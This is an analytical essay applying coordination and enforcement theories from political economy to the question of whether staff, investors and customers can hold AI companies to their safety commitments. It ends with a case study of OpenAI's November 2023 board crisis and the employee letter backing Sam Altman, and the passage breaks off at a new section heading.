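The same mechanism can sometimes restrain a ruler. Officials and soldiers obey a president partly because each expects the others to do so. If he refuses to leave office when his term ends, they may all obey his successor instead. *A Governing Convention?* (2013) adds a condition about performance, using a repeated game to show how an exchange of obedience for satisfactory benefits can be self-enforcing.

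But a ruler can violate a constitution without disrupting anyone's routine. If he ignores a limit on his powers while salaries are still paid and the courts stay open, most people will find it easiest to carry on as before, and their acquiescence protects him. Hardin's mechanism requires less of citizens than Weingast's but also protects them less. It works well against outsiders who want to replace the rules and much less well against an insider who gradually bends them.

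A rule's age may also matter. According to *Crown and Charter* (2012), Hume thought some conventions were so fundamental that ordinary political power could change them only over generations. A rule that people have followed for two years has had little time to become that hard to change.

### What a constitution competes with

The political scientist Peter Ordeshook used Hardin's idea to explain how a constitution becomes self-enforcing. *Constitutional Stability* (Ordeshook 1992) treats a constitution as a coordination device. Ordeshook later called constitutions "equilibrium selection devices", and they have the same role in Weingast's theory.

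In Calvert and Johnson's account, Ordeshook separates the choice of procedures from the choice of policies under those procedures. People can't know which procedure will help them most, and they lose time whenever they reopen the question. A politician who could win today's vote by changing the voting rules has reason to leave them alone, because changing them might start a fight over every later decision. For this to work, the rules must be clear enough for people to plan around. Drafters should also avoid trying to settle every current dispute in the text, since that would reduce support for the constitution and soon leave it out of date.

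Ordeshook also observed that people can coordinate through informal norms, including ones based on ethnicity, language or race. A constitution has to compete with these norms, and it succeeds only if people expect one another to follow it more strongly than they expect one another to follow older loyalties. Citizens may respect a constitution for years and still divide along ethnic lines in a crisis, because each expects the others to do so.

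### Why people need to read the text in the same way

Calvert and Johnson accept that Hardin and Ordeshook improved on contract theory, but they object that both treat the founding agreement as settling the coordination problem for good. New situations keep arising that the text doesn't clearly cover, and people then have to coordinate again, this time on what it means.

In the early 1990s, Poland's president, Lech Wałęsa, claimed powers over the military, the appointment of ministers and the dissolution of parliament, based on readings of the provisional constitution that others thought were strained. He kept some of these powers without having to amend the text, because it was ambiguous and enough people went along with his reading.

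Precedent can't settle every such dispute, because people have to agree on which earlier case the new one resembles. Calvert and Johnson illustrate this with a game by the economist David Kreps in which some payoffs change at random every round, so no two rounds are the same. Past play can guide the players only if they agree on which rounds are alike. In Calvert and Johnson's own model, people argue from principle using similarities they all recognize, and these arguments help them choose among the possible equilibria.

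Such principles can sometimes restrain people who have won under the written rules. In 1994 Hungary's Socialists won a parliamentary majority with 33% of the vote, but they agreed that a committee would need a two-thirds vote, later raised to four-fifths, to propose a permanent constitution. Calvert and Johnson think the party feared that pressing its advantage would make the young constitutional order look illegitimate.

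Kreps extended the idea to firms. Because a firm can't foresee every situation, it gives employees and trading partners a few simple principles for predicting what it will do. He called these principles, and the way a firm conveys them, "corporate culture". Calvert and Johnson reply that Kreps assumes people mainly want to coordinate efficiently. In politics, people also fight over interpretations because some gain from one reading and lose from another. Similar fights are likely in a company that has promised "adequate" safeguards and is about to miss a release date.

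Galligan and Versteeg (2013), in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, note that conventions grow up around a written constitution and can modify some of its provisions or make them obsolete. They suggest that Japan's constitution may have lasted partly because the Supreme Court's restraint marginalised certain clauses. To predict what officials will do, one therefore has to know which clauses they follow.

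### Persistence and goodness

Hardin's argument explains why a constitution lasts, but gives no reason to think a lasting constitution is good. He judged constitutions by whether they work, and argued in his 1999 book that they work only where the important power groups can coordinate for mutual advantage. Egypt's 2012 constitution failed within a year because two hostile camps could not coordinate on it. The condition leaves out groups too weak to threaten the arrangement. Enslaved people in the United States had no such power in 1787, and the Constitution protected slavery for more than seventy years. Ordeshook concludes that the American Civil War should count as a constitutional success, which shows that a stable constitution can be very unjust.

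The theory also needs to explain why many constitutions collapse. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* finds that wars and other crises make collapse more likely, and suggests this is partly because crises lead executives to overstep. This fits Hardin's account reasonably well, since a crisis can disrupt the routines that made the old rules convenient and at the same time give everyone a reason to look for new ones.

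The same study finds that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. This can be a strength, because people can correct a mistake without writing a new constitution. But a document can also last longer than the limits in it, as when a company revises its safety framework to avoid breaking a promise.

### What people rally to

Hardin's argument suggests that in a crisis people will tend to rally to whatever they already coordinate on. His argument doesn't require this to be a document, so it may be a leader or an organisation rather than the organisation's founding text. This prediction is an inference from his theory, though Ordeshook's point about rival loyalties comes close to it.

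Suppose an organisation's charter gives the final say to a board, but the staff have taken their daily instructions from one leader for years. The board and the leader fall out, and everyone has to choose a side quickly. Most of the staff have rarely used the charter, but they have seen one another follow the leader every day. An employee who wants to be on the same side as her colleagues will expect them to choose the leader, so she may choose the leader too, even if she thinks the board is right.

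Leaders can still lose under this prediction. If officials have handed over power after every election for a century, they coordinate on the election result, and a defeated president who tells them to ignore it may get no support. A charter could have the same force in an organisation whose staff used it to make everyday decisions. An observer has to identify the point of coordination before the crisis. Otherwise, they could explain any outcome by claiming that people were coordinated on the winner all along.

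People can also abandon an organisation quickly if someone offers them a way to leave together. In the formula above, a credible joint offer raises q and may lower k. A leader whom people already follow can more easily arrange such an offer, because each person can expect the others to take it seriously.

Loyalty and money can produce the same show of unity as coordination. Any of the three could have moved OpenAI's staff in November 2023, when most of them signed a letter backing Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had just fired. If coordination mattered, people with little to gain from his return should still have signed once they saw that most of their colleagues had, and signatures should have come faster as the count became known. If only money mattered, each person's support should have depended on what they stood to gain, regardless of how many colleagues had signed.

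## What changes when the ruler is a company

The people an AI company depends on can leave it far more easily than citizens can leave a country. A researcher can change employers within weeks, and a business customer can often switch to a rival's model even faster. In this respect, a company should be easier to restrain than a king. But citizens who resist a king are defending their own rights, while people who enforce a company's safety commitment are mostly protecting other people.

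### The game when outsiders are the victims

Suppose the company moves first and either keeps a safety commitment or breaks it. Its employees, investors and customers then decide whether to challenge it. As in Weingast's game, those who challenge give something up, and the challenge works only if enough people join.

Challengers have an advantage against a company because it needs each group for something the others can't provide. Weingast's ruler needs the support of only one of the two groups, so he can favor one at the other's expense. A company can't replace its researchers with more customers, or pay for computing power with staff loyalty. If nearly all the researchers left at once, no amount of money would rebuild the team quickly, so they might win without help from investors or customers. They would still have to coordinate with each other, with each researcher guessing what her colleagues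 would do.

The other change weakens enforcement more. Under divide and conquer, the ruler's victims can at least fight back. When a company releases a model without the tests it promised, most of the people it endangers have no labour, capital or custom to withdraw. The people who can punish the company are mostly in the position of the group that shares the loot, and the company doesn't need to bribe them, because an early release alone may raise revenue and the value of their shares.

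Repeated interaction protects outsiders less than it protects the victims in Weingast's model. In that model, the beneficiary helps the victim because the ruler may turn on the beneficiary next year, and the beneficiary will then need the victim's help. An employee who defends the public can't expect the public to defend her salary in return, so she needs another motive. She may fear the danger herself, think the breach is wrong, or take it as a sign of how the company will treat its promises to her.

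Employees, investors and customers differ in what they lose, gain and see. An employee who leaves too soon forfeits her unvested shares.

| | Employees | Investors | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a breach | The same danger as the public, plus a bad conscience | Lawsuits and lost trust, if the breach comes out | Unsafe products, if the commitment covers them |
| Gain from a breach | More valuable shares | Faster growth | Earlier access to a stronger model |
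| View of a breach | Often direct, but each team sees only a part | Mostly what management reports | Mostly what the company publishes |
| Cost of punishing | Job, unvested shares, sometimes a visa | A fall in the value of shares they keep | The trouble of switching |
| What leaving offers | Often a well-paid job at a rival | Cash, if they find a buyer | A competing model |

Employees are the most likely to see a breach, but they also have the most to lose by punishing it. In the United States, an employer may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. The federal law that protects organising also excludes supervisors, so it may not protect many people who lead research teams.

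Leaving can be a weak punishment. An investor who sells his shares takes no money out of the company, because the buyer pays him. An employee who resigns can no longer see what happens inside the company or influence what her colleagues do next. To be effective, her threat to leave must also convince the company that she would stay if it kept its promise. If the company expects her to leave anyway because a rival has offered her twice the salary, it has no reason to change its plans for her.

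### What shares do to the belief threshold

In the earlier illustration, a group should challenge the ruler if the probability q that others will join is greater than (c + p)/(d + p), where d is the harm, c is the cost of challenging and p is the extra penalty for failure.

Now let g be the amount by which a breach raises the value of an employee's shares, and suppose that a successful challenge would cancel this gain. Success then recovers only d − g, her net harm, so she should challenge if:

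q > (c + p) / (d − g + p)

| Situation | Net harm | c | p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in share value | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Shares gain 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Shares gain 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 |
| No gain, but she risks dismissal | 10 | 2 | 14 | 0.67 |
| Shares gain 5 and she risks dismissal | 5 | 2 | 14 | 0.84 |

When her net harm falls to 2, even certain success would recover only what she loses by challenging, so no belief about her colleagues makes a challenge worthwhile. A safe job offer from elsewhere doesn't help in this case, because even if it cut p to zero, the threshold would still be 2/2, or 1. Unvested shares are especially effective at keeping people quiet because a breach may raise their value and dismissal would take them away.

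Shares can also support a commitment. If a breach would cause a scandal and cut the value of her shares by 3 points, g is −3, her net harm rises to 13 and the threshold falls to 0.42. Whether staff equity protects or undermines a commitment therefore depends on how much investors value it.

The remaining hope is that employees care about outsiders, and they may not have to care very much. Suppose a breach harms other people by 1,000 points in total and the employee by 1 point, while her shares gain 8. If she counts a stranger's loss at a fiftieth of her own, the breach harms her by 1 + 20 − 8, or 13 points, and the threshold is again 0.42. But if she thinks the breach harms other people by only 100 points, the sum is 1 + 2 − 8, or −5, and she is better off letting it stand. Safety commitments often concern small chances of enormous harm, and informed people's estimates of these risks differ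 by far more than a factor of ten. Employees who hold the same shares and care equally about outsiders may therefore disagree about whether a breach is worth resisting.

An employee who cares about outsiders also has to consider the company's rivals. If her challenge drives talent and business to a less careful company, it may undo part of the good it does. If it undoes 4 of the 10 points that success would otherwise recover, her threshold rises from 0.5 to 8/12, or about 0.67. Management can also make this argument, and has an incentive to exaggerate it. The argument is weaker when the threat succeeds, because nobody leaves and the rival gains only from any delay the commitment causes. It would lose most of its force if the rival's staff would punish the same breach.

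### A court that can depose the leader

Some theories are more hopeful. Myerson argues that a leader can recruit supporters more easily if they can remove him, and this fits a company founder rather well. In his model, a leader earns revenue from an island and needs captains to fight for him when challengers arrive. If he deals with each captain separately, he can cheat one without the others finding out.

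If the leader gathers his captains in a court, they can share information. Myerson points out that even a courtier's unexpected absence can alert the others that something is wrong, much as a senior researcher's resignation might. He calls a court weak if the captains can only refuse to fight for the leader next time, and strong if their loss of confidence brings him down at once.

In a numerical example, the island yields 90 in revenue per unit of time and each battle costs a captain 5. A leader without a court can't credibly recruit anyone if he expects his rivals to have more than about 12 captains. A weak court raises this limit to about 16, and a strong court raises it to about 38. When all the rivals form strong courts, each has 30 captains and promises them 83% of the revenue. A leader who refuses to form one then gets no supporters, so competition pushes leaders to accept a check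 on their power.

AI companies compete for researchers in a similar way. A founder who promises them shares, computing power and careful development will recruit more easily if they can hold him to those promises. In the model, the court consists of the captains themselves, so a board of directors with the legal power to dismiss the founder resembles it only if the people whose work the company needs will follow the board.

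The court's first concern is how the leader treats its members. Myerson notes that a leader may be able to cheat people whom the courtiers regard as alien without losing the courtiers' trust. But courtiers can also treat another obligation as part of their bargain with the leader, and then breaking it has the same effect as cheating one of them. Myerson thinks this is most natural when the leader regularly proclaimed his obedience to a constitution while winning supporters. A company that recruited people by talking about safety fits this description because its early employees could reasonably feel that breaking its safety commitments cheats them as well as the public.

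Employees' ability to enforce safety commitments may weaken as the company grows. In Myerson's account, courtiers have to watch whom the leader recruits, because a leader who can always find new supporters has no reason to pay the old ones. Employees of an AI company rarely control hiring. If it doubles its staff in a year, the people who joined because of its safety promises may soon be a minority. If AI systems took over much of the research, the company would need the support of fewer employees.

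### Merchants who stay away together

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) applies similar reasoning to medieval merchants, who resemble customers more than courtiers. Merchants who traded abroad needed the local ruler to protect them and their goods. He wanted their taxes, but once they had arrived he could rob them or let others do it. The merchants usually couldn't fight him, so their main way to punish him was to trade elsewhere.

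A merchant acting alone could do little to deter a city from seizing his goods by threatening to stay away. Suppose a city can seize goods worth 20 from a merchant whose future taxes are worth 2. The city profits from robbing him if he is the only one who stays away afterwards, but loses if more than ten such merchants do. One merchant's threat gets weaker as trade grows, because at the most efficient volume of trade the last merchant to arrive adds almost nothing to the city's revenue.

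An embargo by all the merchants solves this problem but creates two others. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later book chapter on the same model, describes both. Merchants heard about disputes late and interpreted them differently, so they might not agree that the city had broken its promise. They also had a reason to ignore an embargo, because with fewer merchants in town, each was worth more to the ruler, who could then credibly promise to treat those who kept trading well. A guild addressed both problems by deciding when an embargo began and punishing members who broke it. Membership brought valuable trading rights at home, so expulsion was a serious penalty.

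German merchants in the Flemish city of Bruges learned how much this discipline mattered. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, and Bruges made a new agreement after two years of negotiation. The city then kept its promises to the well-organised Italian and Spanish merchants but ignored its promises to the Germans, whose local office could not control traders back home. In 1284 the German towns expelled Bremen from their offices abroad for refusing to join an embargo on Norway. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans left Bruges again, this time alone, and the city gave in and honoured the agreements that followed. It tried to break a later embargo in 1358 by offering privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. The new privileges were very detailed so that neither side could twist their meaning.

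Economists disagree about how tightly a group must control its members to sustain an embargo. von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that the guilds had to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo. If they are right, a small group of researchers whom a company can't easily replace might be able to sustain an embargo against it without a guild's power to punish members.

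A boycott of an AI company has the same problems as an embargo. One subscription is too small to matter, and if many customers leave, the company has good reason to offer discounts to those who remain. Resignations also make the remaining researchers more valuable, so the company can afford to raise their pay. AI researchers have no guild that can expel a colleague who accepts the raise.

The guilds also existed to protect merchants. Bruges cheated even paying visitors when they were badly organised, which suggests that people with no trade to withdraw would have even less protection. Merchants could in principle use an embargo to enforce a city's promise to outsiders, since the city would lose the same revenue whatever their reason for leaving. But they would have to give up their own profits for someone else's safety, and those who cared least about it would be the first to return.

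### A name worth keeping

A company may also keep its promises because its reputation is valuable. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, offered an explanation of how a firm's reputation can outlast the people who run it. As Itoh (2016) summarizes it in *A Retrospective*, the firm is an intangible name under which a series of short-lived employers make decisions, and each employer has an interest in protecting that name.

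Suppose an owner runs a firm for one year. She earns 1 point by treating people fairly and 2 by cheating them, but if she cheats, nobody will trust the firm again. If she can sell the firm's trusted name for more than 1 point, she does better by being fair, even though she will never deal with those people again. The buyer pays for the name because next year's customers and employees will trust it.

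This mechanism enforces a promise to third parties only if the people who deal with the company next year care whether it was kept. A customer who hears that a firm cheated other customers worries that it will cheat him too. If he hears that it skipped a test for biological weapons risk, he may conclude that the firm is dishonest, or only that it was rushing to give him a better product. If investors also conclude that it was rushing to improve the product, the company's name becomes more valuable after the breach.

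Reputation also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a breach. As Itoh explains, the employer usually decides what to do when something unforeseen happens, and employees need the shared principles of the firm's culture to judge whether the decision was fair. A safety framework has the same problem because it has to deal with abilities that no model has yet shown. A broad principle will cover dangers that a precise threshold may miss, but employees may disagree about what the principle requires.

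### Promises to a whole workforce

An employee who does nothing when the company breaks a promise to outsiders might still react when it breaks one to a colleague. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, studied firms that make promises no court will enforce, such as a bonus for good work. He calls a contract bilateral if a worker withdraws her effort only when the firm cheats her, and multilateral if all workers withdraw their effort when the firm cheats any of them.

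Suppose a firm's future relationship with Ann is worth 10 points to it, and it owes her a bonus of 4. Its relationship with Ben is worth 3, and it owes him 5. If each reacts only to their own treatment, the firm will pay Ann and cheat Ben, because cheating him saves 5 and loses only 3. If Ann would also leave, cheating Ben would lose the firm 13, so it pays them both. Under Levin's general condition, a multilateral contract can hold if the combined value of the relationships covers the cost of all the promises, even when some relationships would fail this test alone.

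Some evidence suggests that workforces behave this way. Levin cites research in which managers said they avoided selective layoffs and pay cuts because they expected morale to suffer throughout the firm. Hewlett-Packard and IBM were long known for job security, and both faced widespread discontent when they laid people off in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Firms can also avoid the problem by keeping groups apart. In the 1980s and 1990s, Microsoft employed thousands of long-serving temporary workers. It gave them orange badges instead of blue ones and kept them out of the company picnic. The president of a firm that supplied some of them said "there's not a sense of broken trust" when such an assignment ends.

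Of these theories, this one comes closest to what a safety commitment needs, because employees punish a breach that didn't harm them. They do so because the way the firm treats a colleague is evidence of how it will treat them. A broken promise to the public is weaker evidence of that. If a company weakens its safety framework but pays every bonus on time, its staff have evidence that it treats promises to the public separately from promises to them.

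Levin's model suggests that companies may prefer to make separate promises to workers. Multilateral promises, made to all workers together, are hard to adjust because workers may mistake a necessary change for a betrayal. Separate promises can serve a firm better when conditions change quickly and it has trouble explaining its motives. AI companies work in these conditions, so one could lose much of its workforce if staff mistook an honest correction for a breach.

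In Levin's model, multilateral contracts are weaker when employees have more bargaining power. A firm keeps its promises to protect its own share of the future gains, so the larger the share its employees take, the less it loses when they leave. By the same logic, a company that pays its researchers nearly everything they are worth to it would lose little if they left, unless they were so hard to replace that the whole business would fail.

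### Clubs and their members

Leeson (2011), in *Government, clubs, and constitutions*, makes the strongest claim in favour of private organisations, arguing that clubs keep to their constitutions better than governments do. A club's owners keep its profits, so they lose money if they break the rules and members leave. Members can join a competing club or start their own. People also choose clubs that suit them, so members of the same club tend to agree about what counts as a violation and can leave together when they see one. A government, in contrast, collects taxes from people who disagree about a great deal and mostly can't leave.

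His examples include the land clubs, mining camps and wagon trains of the nineteenth-century American West, which wrote and enforced rules before the federal government arrived. He concedes that leaving is hard for people who have settled in a place, which gives owners some room to exploit them. Owners have less room to do this when they face more competitors. Few companies train frontier AI models, so a customer or researcher who wants a company with firmer commitments may not find one.

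AI companies are otherwise much like Leeson's clubs. They have owners, and people who worry about AI risk can choose to work at the company whose promises they trust most. But a club's constitution is a contract with its members, and its owners profit from satisfying them. A safety framework protects people who don't work for the company, invest in it or buy from it. If customers want a faster release and employees want their shares to rise, the incentives that make a club obey its members will push the company to break its promise to everyone else.

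Sorting can also strengthen or weaken enforcement. It may gather cautious people in one company, where they agree on what counts as a breach. But if they leave after the first breach, the company keeps the employees who minded least, and the second breach will meet less resistance.

Leeson accepts that nearly all goods affect people other than the buyer and that private clubs can't deal with all such effects. He answers that governments do worse, because voters and legislators also impose burdens on other people. That may be a good reason to doubt that regulation will protect outsiders well, but it doesn't give a company's members a reason to protect them.

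### Conditions for punishing a company

Taken together, the models suggest that employees, investors or customers are most likely to enforce a safety commitment when six conditions hold:

- The commitment draws a clear line, so that people who read it separately would agree on whether the company had crossed it.
- The people who could punish a breach can observe it while there is still time to act.
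- They feel the harm. After they count their shares, their conscience and any help to a rival, they still stand to gain from a successful challenge.
- The breach is common knowledge among them.
- They have an outside option they can afford, but would stay if the company kept its promise.
- No better-organised group wants the opposite, such as investors who can offer a raise to every employee who stays.

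The same conditions apply when a company revises its commitments, except that people have to agree that the new text is weaker, since the company has not broken any commitment.

Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A good job offer, for example, can make a challenge worthwhile for an employee who doubts that her colleagues will join. The need to feel the harm is stricter, because people who expect to gain nothing from a successful challenge won't mount one, however clear the breach. They may still be very good at acting together when a dispute threatens their pay, their shares or a leader they trust, because the same clear signals and job offers will help them defend those.

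## The OpenAI employee letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday night nearly every employee had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire him. The employees had acted together quickly and won, but they had done so against the board, the only body with the legal power to hold the company to its mission.

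### A board with a duty to the mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise money, it later set up a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit's board. Under its articles of incorporation, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" and not to advance "the private gain of any person". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

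Investors and employees held stakes in the for-profit arm, with capped returns. Their paperwork carried a prominent notice that the arm existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and by design, investors could not control the board. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* traces later friction on the board to this pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the usual rules for a nonprofit board like OpenAI's when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival AI company, claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. They oversee the chief executive and may dismiss one who isn't advancing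 that mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but nobody has seriously disputed that OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive.

OpenAI's board therefore had the formal power to remove the CEO, but like a constitutional court, it depended on other people to obey its decisions.

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman and president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority could remove a director without warning, and Sutskever and the outsiders were four of the six.

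### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman asking him to join a video call the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). The same day, OpenAI reportedly asked Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, to replace Altman. On Friday's call, Altman learned that he had lost his job. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president within hours. Three researchers also resigned.

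The directors said in a statement on OpenAI's website that they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They added that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission", as IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO* reported. His lack of candor was the only reason they gave, and they gave no example of anything he had hidden or misrepresented.

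Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Soon after, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues to run a new AI unit. This account comes from Bloomberg's reporting in the South China Morning Post article *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

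The staff published their letter on Monday. They demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. They suggested the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as directors. If the board refused, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new unit, which had places for all of them (quoted in Jones 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). The word "may" left each person free to stay, although the staff also warned that they would act "imminently".

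Several news reports gave running totals of signatures during the day. The first two times below are the publication times of two *Fortune* articles, Shontell's *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023) and one by Jones. The last figure comes from *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, an Irish Times article that carries Financial Times reporting. Other final counts ranged from 738 to 745.

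| Monday 20 November (Eastern time) | Signatures | Not yet signed, out of about 770 |
|---|---|---|
| 11:39 a.m. | More than 500 | Fewer than 270 |
| 6:43 p.m. | More than 700 | Fewer than 70 |
| End of the day | 747 | 23 |

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman and Brockman returned to the company, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him, but Hurd did not. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

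### Why people signed so quickly

The letter mentions Microsoft's new unit, which the company announced at about midnight in San Francisco, so nobody can have signed that text earlier. Shontell reported more than 500 signatures before nine the next morning, so hundreds of people had agreed to a public ultimatum overnight.

Employees could coordinate unusually easily over the dismissal because it became common knowledge almost at once. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) appeared on Friday afternoon. By contrast, if one team skips a safety test, most of the staff may not find out for months.

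The staff also had one simple demand, Altman's return, which they could all support even if they disagreed about how fast to build AI or how to sell it. Before the letter came out, many of them posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several with hearts. Posting it was an easy way to show which side they were on before signing a threat. Cason and Mui's experiments suggest that such messages help, especially when they come from people whose support is in doubt.

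As more people signed the letter, each employee could see that she wouldn't be alone. Microsoft's offer reduced what she would lose if the board held out. Other companies also helped. Jones reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees who depended on a US visa.

It is less clear how firm Microsoft's promise was on Monday. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Jones wrote that the company had not commented on plans to hire everyone, and that details of the new unit were unclear. But employees only had to believe the offer, and Nadella's public announcement that Altman would lead the unit made it believable.

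The earlier formula for a person in a large crowd shows how the offer and the count worked together. An employee should sign if f, her social loss from staying out, is greater than c + (1 − s)p. Suppose c, the cost of signing, is 0.5. Microsoft's offer lowers p, the penalty for failure, and the growing count raises s, the chance of success:

| | p | s | She signs if f is above |
|---|---|---|---|
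| No job offer, success uncertain | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's offer, success uncertain | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| No job offer, most colleagues have signed | 6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft's offer, most colleagues have signed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that either a safe job or a long list of names could make signing worthwhile for people who would otherwise have held back. The list probably also raised f, because colleagues notice a missing name more easily when 700 others have signed.

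Senior staff, including Murati and Sutskever, were among the first 500 or so to sign, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Sutskever's signature mattered most because he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He apologised publicly and stayed on the board for the moment, but only three directors still defended the decision. Employees who had trusted his judgement on Friday now had little reason not to sign.

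Finally, employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but nobody had wired the money yet. Bloomberg reported that Thrive was still pressing ahead, assuming Altman would return, while Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him.

### Investors and customers

OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, so they used other forms of pressure. Some considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to press the board to resign, a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg. This would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Venture capital firms also explored legal action, according to The Irish Times, and one person at a fund thought it could come the next day. Within a day of Shear's appointment, Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly called on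 him to quit.

The venture investors stood to lose even if Altman thrived elsewhere. Shontell pointed out that they might have funded a new company led by Altman and Brockman, but they couldn't invest in a unit inside Microsoft. Trading in OpenAI's private shares had dried up on Friday, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars of deals pending. Investors hoping to sell shares in a second sale in early 2024 now had to worry about that sale too.

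Microsoft was in a stronger position. It had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and relied on its models, but Nadella said he would keep working with Altman whether he was at OpenAI or Microsoft. By Monday, Microsoft was open to Altman's return to OpenAI if the directors resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's staff, whom Microsoft had offered to hire, had asked for the same things.

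Customers did less, though The Irish Times reported that some approached rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere to reduce their dependence on OpenAI. They worried about whether the service would last, and there is no sign that they were taking a side on the mission. But their inquiries made a long dispute more damaging to OpenAI.

The board therefore had almost no way to divide and conquer its opponents. Like James II, it had given people with different interests the same grievance, and it had little money and few favours to offer to win any of them back. The people who might have benefited from a more cautious OpenAI were mostly outside the company and could not withdraw anything OpenAI needed.

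### Who drafted the letter, and who felt pushed to sign

Shontell also reported that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. She introduced the claim with "I understand" and named neither the firm nor her source. Bloomberg and the Financial Times don't mention it in their long accounts of the investors' campaign that Monday. The claim may be true, since several investors wanted exactly what the employees demanded in the letter, but one unsourced clause isn't enough to rely on.

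If an investor did help, the letter would be weaker evidence that employees can organise without outside help, but it would still be evidence of what they were willing to sign. Even when employees have a draft to coordinate on, someone still has to persuade 700 of them to sign it.

There is more evidence of pressure on the staff, though much of it comes from the side that lost. McCauley testified in 2026 that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman had phoned employees and told them "There's been an evil coup". Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The Irish Times reported at the time that staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides.

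At least one employee, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has said publicly that he refused to sign. OpenAI later dismissed him. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account and stresses that it is only one side of the story. The account shows that an employee could refuse, as a couple of dozen evidently did, but it does not establish that OpenAI dismissed him for refusing.

One would expect some pressure, since that is how a large group overcomes free-riding. But a signature given under pressure is poor evidence of what the employee wanted. The 97% figure shows that the staff coordinated well, but it overstates how strongly they agreed.

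### A board that would not explain itself

Most of the complaints in the letter concern how the board acted. In the text reproduced in Askhoma's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, the staff wrote that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations despite many requests, and accused them of negotiating in bad faith. They also alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". On this reading, the staff were punishing an authority for using its power arbitrarily. Both the staff and the directors claimed to be defending the mission.

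A later investigation supports part of the complaint. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had rushed the dismissal, had not warned key stakeholders, and had neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond to its concerns. Murati, who had asked the directors for a fuller justification, testified that she had feared the company would fall apart, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

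WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale's wording leaves open whether the dismissal was wise. The staff therefore overturned a lawful decision, even if the directors handled it badly.

The employees' complaint about process doesn't fully explain their demands. Shear had promised to appoint an independent investigator within 30 days, and he said the board's handling of the dismissal had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS. The staff still issued their ultimatum and wanted Altman back before anyone had investigated. They may have thought an inquiry under the old board would be worthless, but they wrote nothing like the November letter when OpenAI later published only the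 summary of WilmerHale's findings instead of the written report many employees had expected.

### What the staff stood to lose

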